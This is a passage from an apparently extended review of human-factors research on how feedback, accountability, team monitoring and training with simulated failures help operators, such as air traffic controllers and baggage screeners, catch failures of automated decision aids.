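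Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested whether simple right-or-wrong feedback helps people decide how far to follow an aid. Eighty students in Tel Aviv acted as quality inspectors, judging from the length of vertical bars in a picture whether to sort a product out or let it pass. Half the products were faulty, and students gained or lost ten points towards a lottery with each decision. They first worked alone and then with an alarm system that showed a red "Sort out" cue or a green "Pass" cue one second after each picture appeared. The cues were right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the others. In each of these groups, 20 of the 40 students were told after every decision whether they had been right.

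Working alone, the students had a sensitivity of about 1.8, compared with 2.6 for the good system and 1.05 for the poor one. With a neutral criterion, a sensitivity of 1.8 means being right about 82% of the time. If a student's errors are independent of the system's, the good system will be right in about two out of three disagreements and the poor one in about one out of three. Students should therefore follow the good system and ignore the poor one when they disagree with it, and feedback over 200 trials should help them do so.

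| System and feedback | Reliance | Compliance | Sensitivity of student and system together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, feedback | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.48 |
| Good system, no feedback | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.00 |
| Poor system, feedback | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.61 |
| Poor system, no feedback | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.60 |

Reliance is how much more reluctant students were to reject a product after a green cue than when they worked alone, measured as a shift in the criterion. Compliance is the opposite shift after a red cue. Feedback increased both, with no reliable difference in this effect between the two systems. With the good system, sensitivity rose significantly but stayed below what students would have achieved by always following the cues. With the poor system, students did worse than on their own, and feedback didn't help. According to the abstract, feedback also raised trust, but the paper's analysis found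 no such effect.

For miss feedback, the worrying result is the increase in reliance. Feedback doubled students' reliance on the good system's green cues, and a green cue on a faulty product corresponds to a conflict without an alert. Wiczorek and Meyer do not report how many of the system's misses the students caught, but we can estimate it roughly if we assume that students started with a neutral criterion and kept their sensitivity of 1.8. The share of missed faults they caught is then the area under the normal curve below 0.9 minus their reliance, which is 62% without feedback and 38% with it. The exact figures depend on these assumptions, but feedback would have had to raise the students' own sensitivity after a green cue by 1.2 to keep the share from falling, which seems unlikely.

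The students thus probably caught fewer of the system's failures but did better overall, because they overruled it less often when it was right. That trade-off is reasonable if a missed fault counts as much as a discarded good product, as it did in the experiment, but not if a missed fault can lead to a collision. With a conflict program that is nearly always right, feedback on every decision would mostly confirm that it was safe to follow the program. Evaluations of such feedback should count the automation's failures separately, because overall accuracy can rise even when operators catch fewer of them.

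When feedback covers only misses, every message is about a failure of the program, so controllers may come to reject a program that helps them far more often than it fails. One remedy is to show operators their own errors beside the automation's.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes experiments in which people learned how their errors compared with those of an automated aid. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three quarters of a second. They gave their own answer before seeing that of an automated "contrast detector". At the end, some students learned how many errors they and the detector had made. All of them then chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly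 chosen trials. Of the students who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. In an experiment by Moes and others, 67% did the same after learning that their aid had made half as many errors as they had.

The students' written explanations suggest why the totals had so little effect. In one experiment, 23% wrote that they trusted the detector less than themselves. Others felt that their reward should depend on their own work, an objection that no error count can address. In a later experiment, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce found that feedback on the detector's superior performance, given after each trial, at the end or both, did reduce reluctance to rely on it. The 2001 report mentions this result but not the size of the reduction, so it offers little help in choosing among the three schedules.

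The results were quite different when the detector answered first. Students were wrong 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpret as relying on it too much. The pattern was the same whether the detector was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, although the students had learned its reliability early on. Conflict detection is closer to this version of the experiment, since the absence of an alert may influence the controller before they have compared the two tracks. Telling the controller that the program makes fewer errors overall could then increase overreliance.

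It is more useful to compare the controller and the program only on the cases where they disagreed. Even the student inspectors, who were less accurate than the good system, would have been right in about one in three of their disagreements with it. If a controller's doubts are justified that often, they are worth a few seconds of checking, even if the program is more accurate overall.

### Telling operators which errors to expect

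People often start with a high opinion of automation. Before one of the photograph experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues told students that their aid was not perfect and asked how many errors it would make in 200 trials. The average guess was about 14 for an automated aid and 46 for a human one. Telling operators about the automation's record could correct such expectations before the first failure, but the information has to describe the right kind of error.

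Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System*, had 70 adults search sonar images for underwater mines. An automated target recogniser drew a rectangle around anything it took for a mine. It worked at two settings with the same sensitivity, for 100 images each, of which half contained a mine:

| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
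|---|---|---|
| False alarms, in 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Misses, in 50 images with a mine | 11 | 5 |
| Chance of a mine if there is a rectangle | 87% | 79% |
| Chance of a mine if there is no rectangle | 20% | 12% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. With fewer false alarms, for instance, 55 images had no rectangle, and 11 of them contained a mine.

Before each block, one group learned whether the system would give many or few false alarms, and the other group did not. The uninformed group reported mines more readily when the system gave many false alarms (average criterion 1.01) than when it gave few (1.12). The informed group's criterion hardly changed (1.09 with many, 1.12 with few). Informed participants also trusted the system more, but they were no better at telling images with a mine from those without.

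Knocton and colleagues consider the steadier criterion an advantage, because the share of images with a mine was the same at both settings. But a steady criterion isn't obviously right for catching mines the system misses. An image without a rectangle was nearly twice as likely to contain a mine when the system gave few false alarms, so operators should have searched those images harder at that setting. The participants could hardly have worked this out, because the message gave a percentage only for false alarms.

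The wording of that message was also misleading. Participants heard that the system would give a false alarm in 24% or 12% of the trials, but these were percentages of the images without a mine. The shares of all trials were half as large. A controller who hears that a program "misses 5%" could likewise think that it misses 5% of conflicts, or that 5% of the aircraft pairs without an alert are in conflict, which would be much worse. The message should give the counts, as in "the program missed 5 of last month's 100 conflicts".

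The participants were novices, and the experiment tested a warning given in advance, with no feedback on mines they had missed. The experiment is still relevant to control rooms, where a software update may change how readily a program gives alerts. Controllers who don't know about the change may unconsciously adjust to it. If the update reduces false alarms but makes the program miss more conflicts, controllers should learn about the misses too, or they may simply welcome having fewer alerts.

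### Accuracy or speed

Feedback on an operator's own performance can concern accuracy or response speed. In *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, Diaz and Hancock (2025) review earlier experiments on sustained monitoring and report that accuracy feedback tends to improve detection but slow responses, while speed feedback makes people faster but less accurate.

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) studied the effects of accuracy feedback in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. They analysed results from 595 students who watched characters flash on a screen for 40 milliseconds each. The students had to press a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. Each of the five blocks had 90 characters, including 15 zeros. After each block, about half of the students saw an accuracy score, their hit rate minus their false-alarm rate,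 and the others saw only that the block had ended.

Students who saw their score detected about 6 percentage points more zeros and had a false-alarm rate about 1 point lower. Their sensitivity fell by only 0.03 per block, compared with 0.17 in the other group. They therefore performed the task better, rather than just pressing the key more readily. Since this was summary feedback, it may have worked by keeping students engaged in a task that lasted only nine minutes.

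Accuracy feedback may also work by making people take more time. In the preprint *Slowing Down Responses Improves Sustained Attention in Go/NoGo Task*, the first experiment found that people who slowed down after feedback made fewer attention errors on the trials that followed, though not over whole blocks. A second experiment with 60 people did find fewer lapses over whole blocks. But in *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* (Steinkrauss, Shaikh and colleagues, 2023), feedback given when people responded particularly fast slowed them down but, as Robison and colleagues point out, hardly changed their error rates.

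Diaz and Hancock also ran an experiment with immediate feedback on each miss. It is one of the closer parallels to feedback on missed automation failures, although it involved no automation. Students watched two-digit numbers for half an hour and had to respond when the two digits were equal or differed by one, which happened about twice a minute. One group saw the word "Hit", "Miss" or "False Alarm" along with their response time in milliseconds. Another saw a happy face after a hit and an angry face after a miss or false alarm. The other three groups saw a neutral face, the word "Saved" or nothing.

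Among the 119 students in the analysis, those who saw words and times responded faster than those who received no feedback. No group was significantly more accurate than another. Diaz and Hancock suggest that exact times gave students a goal to aim for. A person who sees "Miss" learns that something went wrong but gets no such goal, and in this task also got no clue about how to do better. The result is not strong evidence against miss feedback, because all groups improved with practice and the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference in accuracy.

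Robison and colleagues list several experiments in which feedback did not improve monitoring, and others in which even false feedback improved it. If false feedback can help, part of the benefit must come from something other than the information in the message.

When a controller has missed a developing conflict, it is better to stress accuracy than speed. Conflicts usually take minutes to develop, so a few seconds' delay in responding rarely matters, and a message such as "You reacted 40 seconds later than your colleagues" may encourage hurried glances. However, more careful checks take longer, and a controller with one spare minute can check six pairs of aircraft at 10 seconds each but only four at 15 seconds each. Slower checks are worthwhile for someone who looks at the right pairs without noticing the conflict, but they will hurt someone who already checks too few. The laboratory tasks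 cannot show how large either effect would be, because participants responded to one item at a time and never had to choose where to look.

### Three messages about one missed conflict

Suppose the supervisor has reconstructed the conflict between the two airliners and found that the controller never looked at the pair. The following messages could all be true:

1. "From 14:06, these two aircraft were level at 35,000 feet and converging. The program gave no alert because it had an old flight plan in which one of them descended. You were rerouting other traffic and did not check this pair."
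2. "You caught three of the last five conflicts that the program missed."
3. "The program failed to alert on 5 of last month's 100 conflicts. In 4 of those 5, it was using an outdated flight plan."

The first message is likely to make the controller compare altitudes with flight plans, especially after a plan has changed. It gives them a specific action to take in a situation they can recognise. But it may prepare them only for this failure. If the program's next miss has a different cause, such as an unexpected change in speed, the time they spend on flight plans may even reduce their chance of catching it.

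The second message is likely to make the controller check more, or intervene more readily, without showing them where to look. They can raise the hit rate by turning aircraft at the slightest doubt, so the message should also give the number of unnecessary interventions. The score that Robison and colleagues used does not guard against this well enough when failures are rare. It would have improved from 55 to 65 in the earlier example, where controllers caught two more failures but raised about 99 more false alarms.

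A score of three out of five is also a very uncertain measure of skill. A controller who catches 80% of such conflicts in the long run will catch three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time. A supervisor who gives this message to everyone with a low score will therefore reach many controllers who were just unlucky.

The third message mainly changes what the controller expects of the program. With the first sentence alone, someone who thought that the program never failed may check more, while someone who expected 20 failures may check less. The second sentence makes the information much more useful. In the earlier example, a controller who could check only 4 of 20 pairs had a 20% chance of finding the missed conflict. Now suppose that 3 of the 20 pairs include an aircraft whose flight plan has recently changed, and that such pairs account for 80% of the program's misses. If the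 controller checks these three and one other pair, the chance rises to

0.80 + 0.20 × (1/17) = 0.81

with no extra checks and no general loss of trust in the program. The calculation assumes that last month's pattern will continue, and five failures are thin evidence for that. The supervisor should look at more of them, and at the reason for the outdated flight plans, before sending all controllers to check one kind of pair.

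In this case, the first message works well with the second sentence of the third, because the controller did not look and now learns what was overlooked and why similar pairs deserve attention. If the controller had seen the conflict and deferred to the program, the supervisor should leave out most of the first message and explain that an outdated plan is a good reason to act without an alert. None of the three messages would help a controller much if they had compared the tracks and misjudged them. That controller needs to see when each aircraft would have reached the crossing point, and then to practise on other pairs.

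## Individual and team feedback, and the effect of expecting it

In many control centres, two controllers share a sector. One talks to the aircraft while the other plans ahead and coordinates with neighbouring sectors, but both can see the traffic. If the conflict-detection program fails and neither controller notices, a supervisor can tell each of them privately what they overlooked, or tell the pair that they missed a conflict as a team.

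Individual feedback shows each person what to do differently. Team feedback can reveal problems in how two people work together, such as each assuming the other was watching the northern half of the sector. It also spares people some embarrassment. But a controller who hears that "the two of you caught three of the last five" can't tell how much their own checks contributed, and may suspect that nobody else can tell either.

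### Why two people may catch no more than one

People often put less effort into monitoring when they share it with someone else, which psychologists call social loafing. A second person should make monitoring much safer if both work as hard as they would alone.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, studied 36 people, nearly all students, in a simulated chemical plant. Participants used mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened valves in the right sequence to exchange coolant, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two readings, such as temperature and pressure. Some worked alone, while others learned that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same automation and that only the team's result would count. A partition hid the partner's screen, and the two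 were not allowed to talk.

Over 48 minutes and 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people with a partner each checked 85 (F(1, 34) = 4.89, p = .03). Those working alone checked slightly more as time went on, while those with a partner checked slightly less. At least one partner checked 125 of the diagnoses, which was not significantly more than people working alone checked (p = .18), though an experiment this small could easily miss a real advantage of that size. Still, two partners checking independently at the rate of people working alone would have covered about 137.

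Participants with a partner did not report feeling significantly less motivated or less liable for the result, so asking controllers whether they still check carefully would probably not reveal a decline in checking.

The automation in that experiment never failed, so the results are only about checking. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) also measured how many failures people found, and added a condition with individual feedback. In two experiments, participants handled several tasks at once, including monitoring and cross-checking automation.

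| Condition | Individual performance | Pair compared with one person working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Comparison group | – |
| In a pair, with only team performance evaluated | Significantly fewer cross-checks, 25% fewer failures found | No better |
| In a pair, expecting individual feedback after the experiment | Similar to working alone | Better |

To see how much is at stake, suppose that a person working alone finds 80% of failures. With a loss of 25%, each partner finds 60%, and if they miss failures independently, the pair finds

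1 − 0.40² = 0.84

of them, hardly more than one person. If both partners find 80%, the pair finds 96%. The pair would then miss 4 failures in 100 instead of 16.

The feedback was to come only after the experiment, so the result shows the effect of being held accountable. It does not show whether hearing about one missed failure helps a person catch the next one.

Expecting feedback improved the performance of people in pairs only to the level of people working alone. Someone working alone already knows they are responsible for any miss, so expecting feedback may add little for a controller with sole charge of a sector. Testing that would require two groups of people working alone, only one of which expects feedback. Controllers who share a sector have partly different jobs, which may leave less room for loafing than when both people do the same task.

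However, laboratory experiments may understate the problem. The Robohub article *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* describes a later experiment, *Lean back or lean in* (2023), in which people found fewer defects when they believed they were working in a team with a robot. Onnasch, one of the researchers, expects a much greater loss of motivation in longer routine shifts with little monitoring and feedback. The article also notes that loafing is hard to reproduce in a laboratory because participants know someone is watching them.

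### Explaining the errors to crews

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, also compared one-person crews with two-person crews. In a desktop flight simulation, 144 students worked in 48 crews of each size. An automated aid announced events that needed a response, but it failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction six times. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number.

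Loafing is only one possible explanation. The pilot made all the responses, while the co-pilot helped to monitor but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and may have missed events while working on them.

Skitka also varied what crews were told about the aid. Some were told that they could verify its instructions, and others that they had to. A third group was told that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what two kinds of error result, and how to prevent them. This group followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for crews who had to verify and 3.84 for crews who could choose to. It did not miss significantly fewer of the events that the aid failed to announce than the other groups did. Adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction had no significant effect on either kind of error.

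Explaining the problem in general terms did not help with unannounced events. These resemble a conflict without an alert, which is where a controller would need the help most. Perhaps people remember the warning when the aid gives a wrong instruction, but have nothing to remind them when it gives none. Feedback about a particular miss could help by giving them a situation to watch for.

### What accountability does

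Accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain one's actions to somebody. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) distinguishes it from responsibility, an obligation to do something. Two controllers can both be responsible for a sector without either expecting to explain a particular miss.

Wilkins, citing earlier research by Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and others, writes that accountability reduces both omission errors (missing what the automation fails to announce) and commission errors (following its wrong advice). *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a related benefit among 52 undergraduates identifying targets in a simulated combat task. Participants made more identification errors with a 60% reliable aid than with an 80% reliable one, but this difference disappeared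 among those who were held accountable. The study had two levels of reliability and two of accountability, which leaves about 13 people per combination, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline-type "glass-cockpit" pilots, who fly with computerised displays, in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, in which case persuading other pilots that they are accountable would achieve little. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also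 describe their results in terms of people who perceived themselves as accountable.

Pilots may have responded less than students because they are already used to answering for their actions, so an experimenter's demand that they do so adds little. Controllers are probably more like pilots than students in this respect. Announcing reviews is therefore most likely to help where two controllers monitor the same automation and neither expects anyone to find out which of them missed a failure.

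Wilkins's own experiment tested whether accountability works without an authority figure in the room. Forty people played a game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in both players' scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The game did not test failure detection, and few controllers would believe that nobody records what they do. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. A controller who goes weeks without seeing a failure may well forget the promised review.

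Who conducts the review could matter too. Wilkins cites a literature review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know their audience's views. A supervisor can announce reviews before a shift, but controllers usually know the supervisor's opinions. If they know that the supervisor likes early intervention, they may turn more aircraft unnecessarily, so the review should cover unnecessary turns as well as misses.

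### Watching a playback as a team

The FAA has tested team feedback in simulated air traffic control. *The Effects of Performance Feedback on Air Traffic Control Team Coordination* (Bailey and Thompson, 2000) describes a study of 240 adults recruited through a temporary employment agency and grouped into teams of four. Each person controlled one sector, and every aircraft had to pass through three sectors before landing in the fourth.

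The teams trained for two hours. In half the teams, members watched a computer replay of their own performance after each exercise and looked for ways to improve it, without talking to each other. In the others, members watched a replay of the whole team and discussed it with a facilitator. Each team then worked at one of three traffic densities.

| Average aircraft per sector | Aircraft reaching destination: individual replay | Aircraft reaching destination: team replay | Safety errors: individual replay | Safety errors: team replay |
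|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 69% | 89% | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| 2.7 | 50% | 44% | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| 3.6 | 29% | 25% | 19.0 | 17.7 |

At the lowest density, teams that had discussed a team replay got more aircraft to their destinations and felt more cohesive. At the two higher densities, neither measure differed significantly. Bailey and Thompson suggest that people may have had too little time to coordinate, or that the discussions needed more structure.

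Even the gain at low density is less certain than it looks. Bailey and Thompson analysed the participants as separate cases, although teammates handled the same aircraft and so shared much of their result. They were effectively comparing two groups of about ten teams each. Every team also watched some kind of replay, so the experiment can't show whether a replay is better than none. The group discussion may have helped more than the replay.

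The study tested coordination and included no conflict-detection automation that could fail. Its closest measure to missed conflicts was safety errors, which included violations of the five-mile separation rule. These errors hardly differed between the two kinds of replay at any traffic density. A team replay may teach controllers to hand over aircraft at a better moment without helping any of them notice that two aircraft are converging.

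Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, who studied debriefs (guided discussions of a recent experience), advise that the participants, the topic and what is measured afterwards should all concern either the individual or the team. If two controllers each thought the other was watching a pair of aircraft, they need to discuss it together, and the supervisor should later look at how they divide the work. If one controller saw the pair but misjudged the distance, discussing it with the whole team wastes most people's time.

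Feedback can also come from a colleague. In *Effects of two types of intra-team feedback* (2000), command-and-control teams improved when members could monitor performance or engage in "team self-correction", but monitoring led to better performance. A second controller who notices a miss could point it out immediately, but this would not help with failures that both controllers overlook.

### Naming misses without discouraging reports

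The computer in such experiments records what each participant does, so nobody has to report their own errors. In a control centre, some misses become known only if a controller mentions them. For instance, the controller of the two airliners at 35,000 feet may learn of the conflict only when the pilot asks for a turn. If reporting this leads to a bad appraisal or jokes in the break room, the controller may keep quiet next time. The supervisor then has less to give feedback on, and the technicians don't learn that the program was using an outdated flight plan.

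A fall in reports can also look like success. Suppose radar recordings show that controllers missed 40 conflicts in the six months before their centre introduced individual feedback, and reported 10 of them. In the next six months, they missed 30 and reported 4. Misses fell by a quarter, but anyone counting only reports would think they fell by 60%. The share of misses that controllers reported dropped from 25% to 13%, which should worry the centre even though detection seems to have improved.

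Aviation has long dealt with this problem by separating reports from discipline. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA, so reports do not go directly to the regulator, and NASA removes names before sharing them. Anonymity limits feedback, however, because a supervisor who receives an anonymous report can warn everyone about outdated flight plans but can't speak to the controller who missed the conflict.

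That drawback is smaller than it seems, because a controller who reports a miss already knows about it. Individual feedback is most useful for misses the controller never noticed, which have to be found through recordings or by someone else. A centre could therefore use recordings for private, individual feedback and turn voluntary reports into anonymous lessons for everybody. Controllers would need a firm assurance that a voluntary report will not be used against them, even if recordings show the same event.

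Private feedback can make people feel accountable even without a penalty. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, expecting individual feedback was enough to restore checking. Controllers have more to lose than volunteers in an experiment, so even mild feedback may feel like a threat to them. A supervisor should therefore tell them beforehand who will see it. According to *Post-Training Feedback*, debriefs work best with specific examples of both good and bad performance. Replaying a conflict the controller caught without an alert alongside one they missed shows what a successful check looked like and makes the review less of a search for mistakes.

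## Training failures and inserted test events as occasions for feedback

Operators can get feedback on a missed automation failure only after they miss one, which rarely happens when the automation is good. Suppose a conflict alert program fails to alert on 5 of a centre's 100 conflicts a month, and 50 controllers share the traffic equally. Each controller will meet a failure about once in ten months. A controller who catches 60% of failures will miss one about every two years, so a supervisor can give this feedback only that often. If the program improves and fails on only 1 conflict in 100, the interval grows to about ten years.

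Feedback this rare is unlikely to build a habit of checking. A centre can give operators more failures to catch by making the automation fail during training or by inserting fictional events into live work. In both cases, the centre knows in advance where the failure is, so it can tell the operator about a miss immediately.

### Unannounced faults in training

Operators can learn that automation can fail by being warned, by experiencing a failure, or by being told that they missed one. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology have compared warnings with the other two methods in a simulated spacecraft. Engineering students supervised its life-support system. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check the aid against the raw data, but each tank level, flow rate or graph appeared only when they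 clicked on it and vanished after 10 seconds. This let the researchers count the checks without an eye tracker.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied faults for which a diagnostic aid raised no alarm, the equivalent of a conflict without an alert. They warned all 24 students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid failed to announce two of the ten faults for half of the students and announced all ten for the other half. The students in the first group wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each of three 20-minute units the experimenter used these notes to tell them how well they had detected faults.

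The test lasted 100 minutes. The aid announced nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, announced two more and missed the thirteenth.

| | Failures and feedback in training | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid reported no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 18% | 80% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 18% | 22% |

The students who had met failures in training checked more than those who had only been warned, though with so few people the difference was only just significant. They kept up this checking through the nine faults that the aid announced correctly. Only 2 of these 11 students missed the first unannounced fault, compared with apparently 8 of the 10 who had only been warned. By the second unannounced fault the warned group had caught up, with apparently 2 of 9 missing it.

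The students who received only a warning caught 20% of unannounced faults at first and 78% after encountering one. The second fault was probably not much easier than the first, because the other group did equally well on both. The percentages cover the whole group, so the improvement is not the selection effect that makes people who missed one failure look better at the next.

Students who missed the fault may have learned from noticing it too late. Bahner and colleagues counted a miss if a student had not responded by the time a reading left the outer limits of its range. A student who noticed a minute later had therefore missed the fault but still found out that the aid had failed. A controller who never notices a conflict cannot learn from it in this way.

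The experiment cannot show how much the feedback contributed. The group that received feedback had also experienced two failures, kept a written record of faults, and known that the experimenter would look at it. Any of these could have made them check more.

### One wrong diagnosis at the start

Another Berlin experiment tested the effect of a single failure and how long that effect lasts while the aid works correctly. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describe the same four groups of students and report the same results to the decimal. The second experiment in the 2012 paper is evidently the one Reichenbach and colleagues had already reported, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

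In this experiment the aid always raised the alarm but sometimes named the wrong fault, so the experiment tested automation bias more than a failure to monitor. All 88 students had practised diagnosing faults by hand for four hours and passed a test. They were all told that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should always check its diagnosis.

The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. If they accepted it, they learned of the error from the simulation itself, because the alarm light stayed red and they had to control the system by hand until they had ordered the right repair and it was complete. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The other half had the same sequence without the early failure. The table shows how many students accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

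| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No early failure | One early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The difference in the totals is significant (p < .03), but nearly all of it comes from the students who had seen only five correct diagnoses. Among those who had seen 20, the groups with and without the early failure differed by one student. With groups this small, the results can't show that the benefit faded, and they give little support to the claim that it lasted.

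The results for checking are more encouraging. Among students who saw 20 correct diagnoses, those who experienced an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, and those who did not looked at 92.0%. The group without an early failure therefore skipped about three times as many readings. The gap did not shrink significantly over the two hours.

Trust, by contrast, fell sharply after the early failure and needed about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. In the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, three or four successes made up for a failure. Recovery was perhaps slower here because a wrong repair in a failing spacecraft is more memorable than a wrong hint about a picture. A program that catches 95% of conflicts misses one in 20 on average, so at this rate a controller's trust would recover only shortly before the next failure.

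The students thus regained their trust but kept checking. The drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator still trusted the car less after the failure, but they stopped their extra monitoring as soon as it was over. One possible reason is that an alarm reminds students to check, while nothing reminds a driver on a quiet road. An operator who gets no alert about a conflict is more like the driver. However, the students who met unannounced faults in training also had no alarm to remind them, and their extra checks lasted at least until the aid failed again.

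### Students who had seen the evidence

The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and the researchers asked which readings the student had looked at and what those readings had shown. Five of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it.

Four of the five students who accepted the diagnosis could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been far too low. The fifth knew all the facts that contradicted the diagnosis but could not give a clear reason for accepting it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 had gaps in their recall.

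The first experiment in the 2012 paper supports the same conclusion. Of 18 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings they needed to check it. Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on the readings that did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than they did on any other fault. Manzey and colleagues conclude that these students checked the readings without taking in what they showed.

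Of the 11 students who missed the failure in the experiment with 88 people, 6 did not look at everything, 4 looked without noticing, and 1 deferred to the aid. Telling all of them to check more would have been the wrong message for nearly half. Someone who opens the right readings without taking them in might do better if they had to state each value before accepting a diagnosis, although neither experiment tested this. For a controller, the equivalent would be saying both altitudes aloud instead of just glancing at the two labels.

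### Warning, encounter and feedback compared

Both experiments warned every participant, so they can show what a warning alone achieves. In the table below, "error" means missing an unannounced fault in Bahner and colleagues' experiment and accepting a wrong diagnosis in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment.

| Students | Failures met before | How they learned of them | Error at the next failure |
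|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner, warning only | None | – | 80% |
| Same students, later in the test | One | Probably from the readings | 22% |
| Bahner, failures in training | Two | Own checks or the experimenter | 18% |
| Reichenbach, no early failure | None | – | 20% |
| Reichenbach, early failure | One | Own checks or the red alarm light | 5% |

In both experiments, students who had received only a warning did worst. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* likewise concludes that instructions do not prevent automation bias. The Berlin students did make fewer errors when they had already encountered the kind of failure they later faced, so training with failures can at least reduce errors.

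No group in the table met failures without any way of learning what it had missed. The closest case is the gauge experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which some participants met 70 failures, had little sign of the ones they missed, and still caught few. Meeting failures therefore seems to help mainly when people notice them at the time or soon afterwards. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same unannounced faults, letting the readings return to normal without an alert after a miss, and telling only one group what it had missed.

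For a control centre, this means that the instructor has to point out each silent conflict the trainee misses in a simulator session, because the session is not enough by itself.

The session also has to contain more failures than real work does. The Berlin aid failed to announce 2 of 10 faults in training, and a controller who practises with a program that misses 20% of conflicts may come to expect the same of the real one. The instructor should therefore tell trainees how often the real program misses conflicts. Even so, trainees in a simulator know that something is likely to go wrong, so good results there may partly reflect alertness they won't have on an ordinary shift.

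### Threat image projection in baggage screening

An inserted test reaches operators during an ordinary shift. Airport baggage screening has used such tests for years, because screeners watch X-ray images for hours and weapons are extremely rare. The method, threat image projection, adds fictional weapons to the images of real bags. Badea (2021), in *Gamification*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes it as a model for air traffic control. A test goes as follows:

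1. The computer takes a picture of a prohibited item, such as a firearm, from a library and lays it over the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The item's angle, the objects overlapping it and the clutter in the bag determine how hard it is to see.
2. The screener does not know whether the bag contains a test item, and either reports a threat or lets the bag through.
3. The computer records the response.
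4. If the screener reported the item, the screen immediately shows that it was fictional. If the screener let the bag through, the computer can announce the miss just as quickly, because it knows what was in the image.
5. If the screener reported a threat and the computer had not inserted one, staff treat the threat as real and search the bag.

The message after a miss gives immediate feedback on a single event, which a control centre can rarely do in live work. Because the bag is still on the screen, the message can also show the screener where the test item was.

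Frequent tests also let supervisors measure performance. A screener who gets eight test items per shift has 160 results after 20 shifts. If the screener's true detection rate is 80%, the measured rate will almost always fall between 74% and 86%. A supervisor who knows only that a controller caught three of the five conflicts the automation missed has a much less precise estimate.

Badea cites Hofer and Schwaninger as evidence that the method works. They found that a higher rate of threats improves detection if the library of fictional items is varied. This is limited evidence for miss feedback, because more frequent threats give screeners both more feedback and more reason to expect a threat in the next bag. In visual search, bursts of frequent targets can make people more willing to report rare ones, so a higher hit rate may come partly from a lower criterion for reporting a threat. To find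 out, an airport would have to compare how many harmless bags screeners stop with and without the tests.

Screeners also differ from controllers because they do the searching themselves, so a screener who misses a weapon has misread an image they were looking at. A controller who misses a silent conflict may never have looked at the two aircraft. Hit rates from baggage screening therefore do not show how much such tests would increase checking of a program that almost always works.

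### Fictional aircraft among real ones

Badea adapted the idea by adding fictional aircraft to a simulated sector where automation controlled all the real traffic. The participants were 16 students and staff at Delft, only one of whom had trained as a controller. For 67 minutes, they supervised about 11 aircraft and reported anything unusual. There were seven anomalies, such as two aircraft getting too close, an aircraft flying too near restricted airspace, or one heading for the wrong exit. Then the automation signalled that it had failed, and participants controlled the traffic by hand for 12 minutes.

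Half of the participants also had to steer fictional aircraft, about two at a time, through the sector. The automation ignored these aircraft, so they had to keep them clear of the real ones. The extra task was meant to keep these participants busy with the display they were supposed to monitor.

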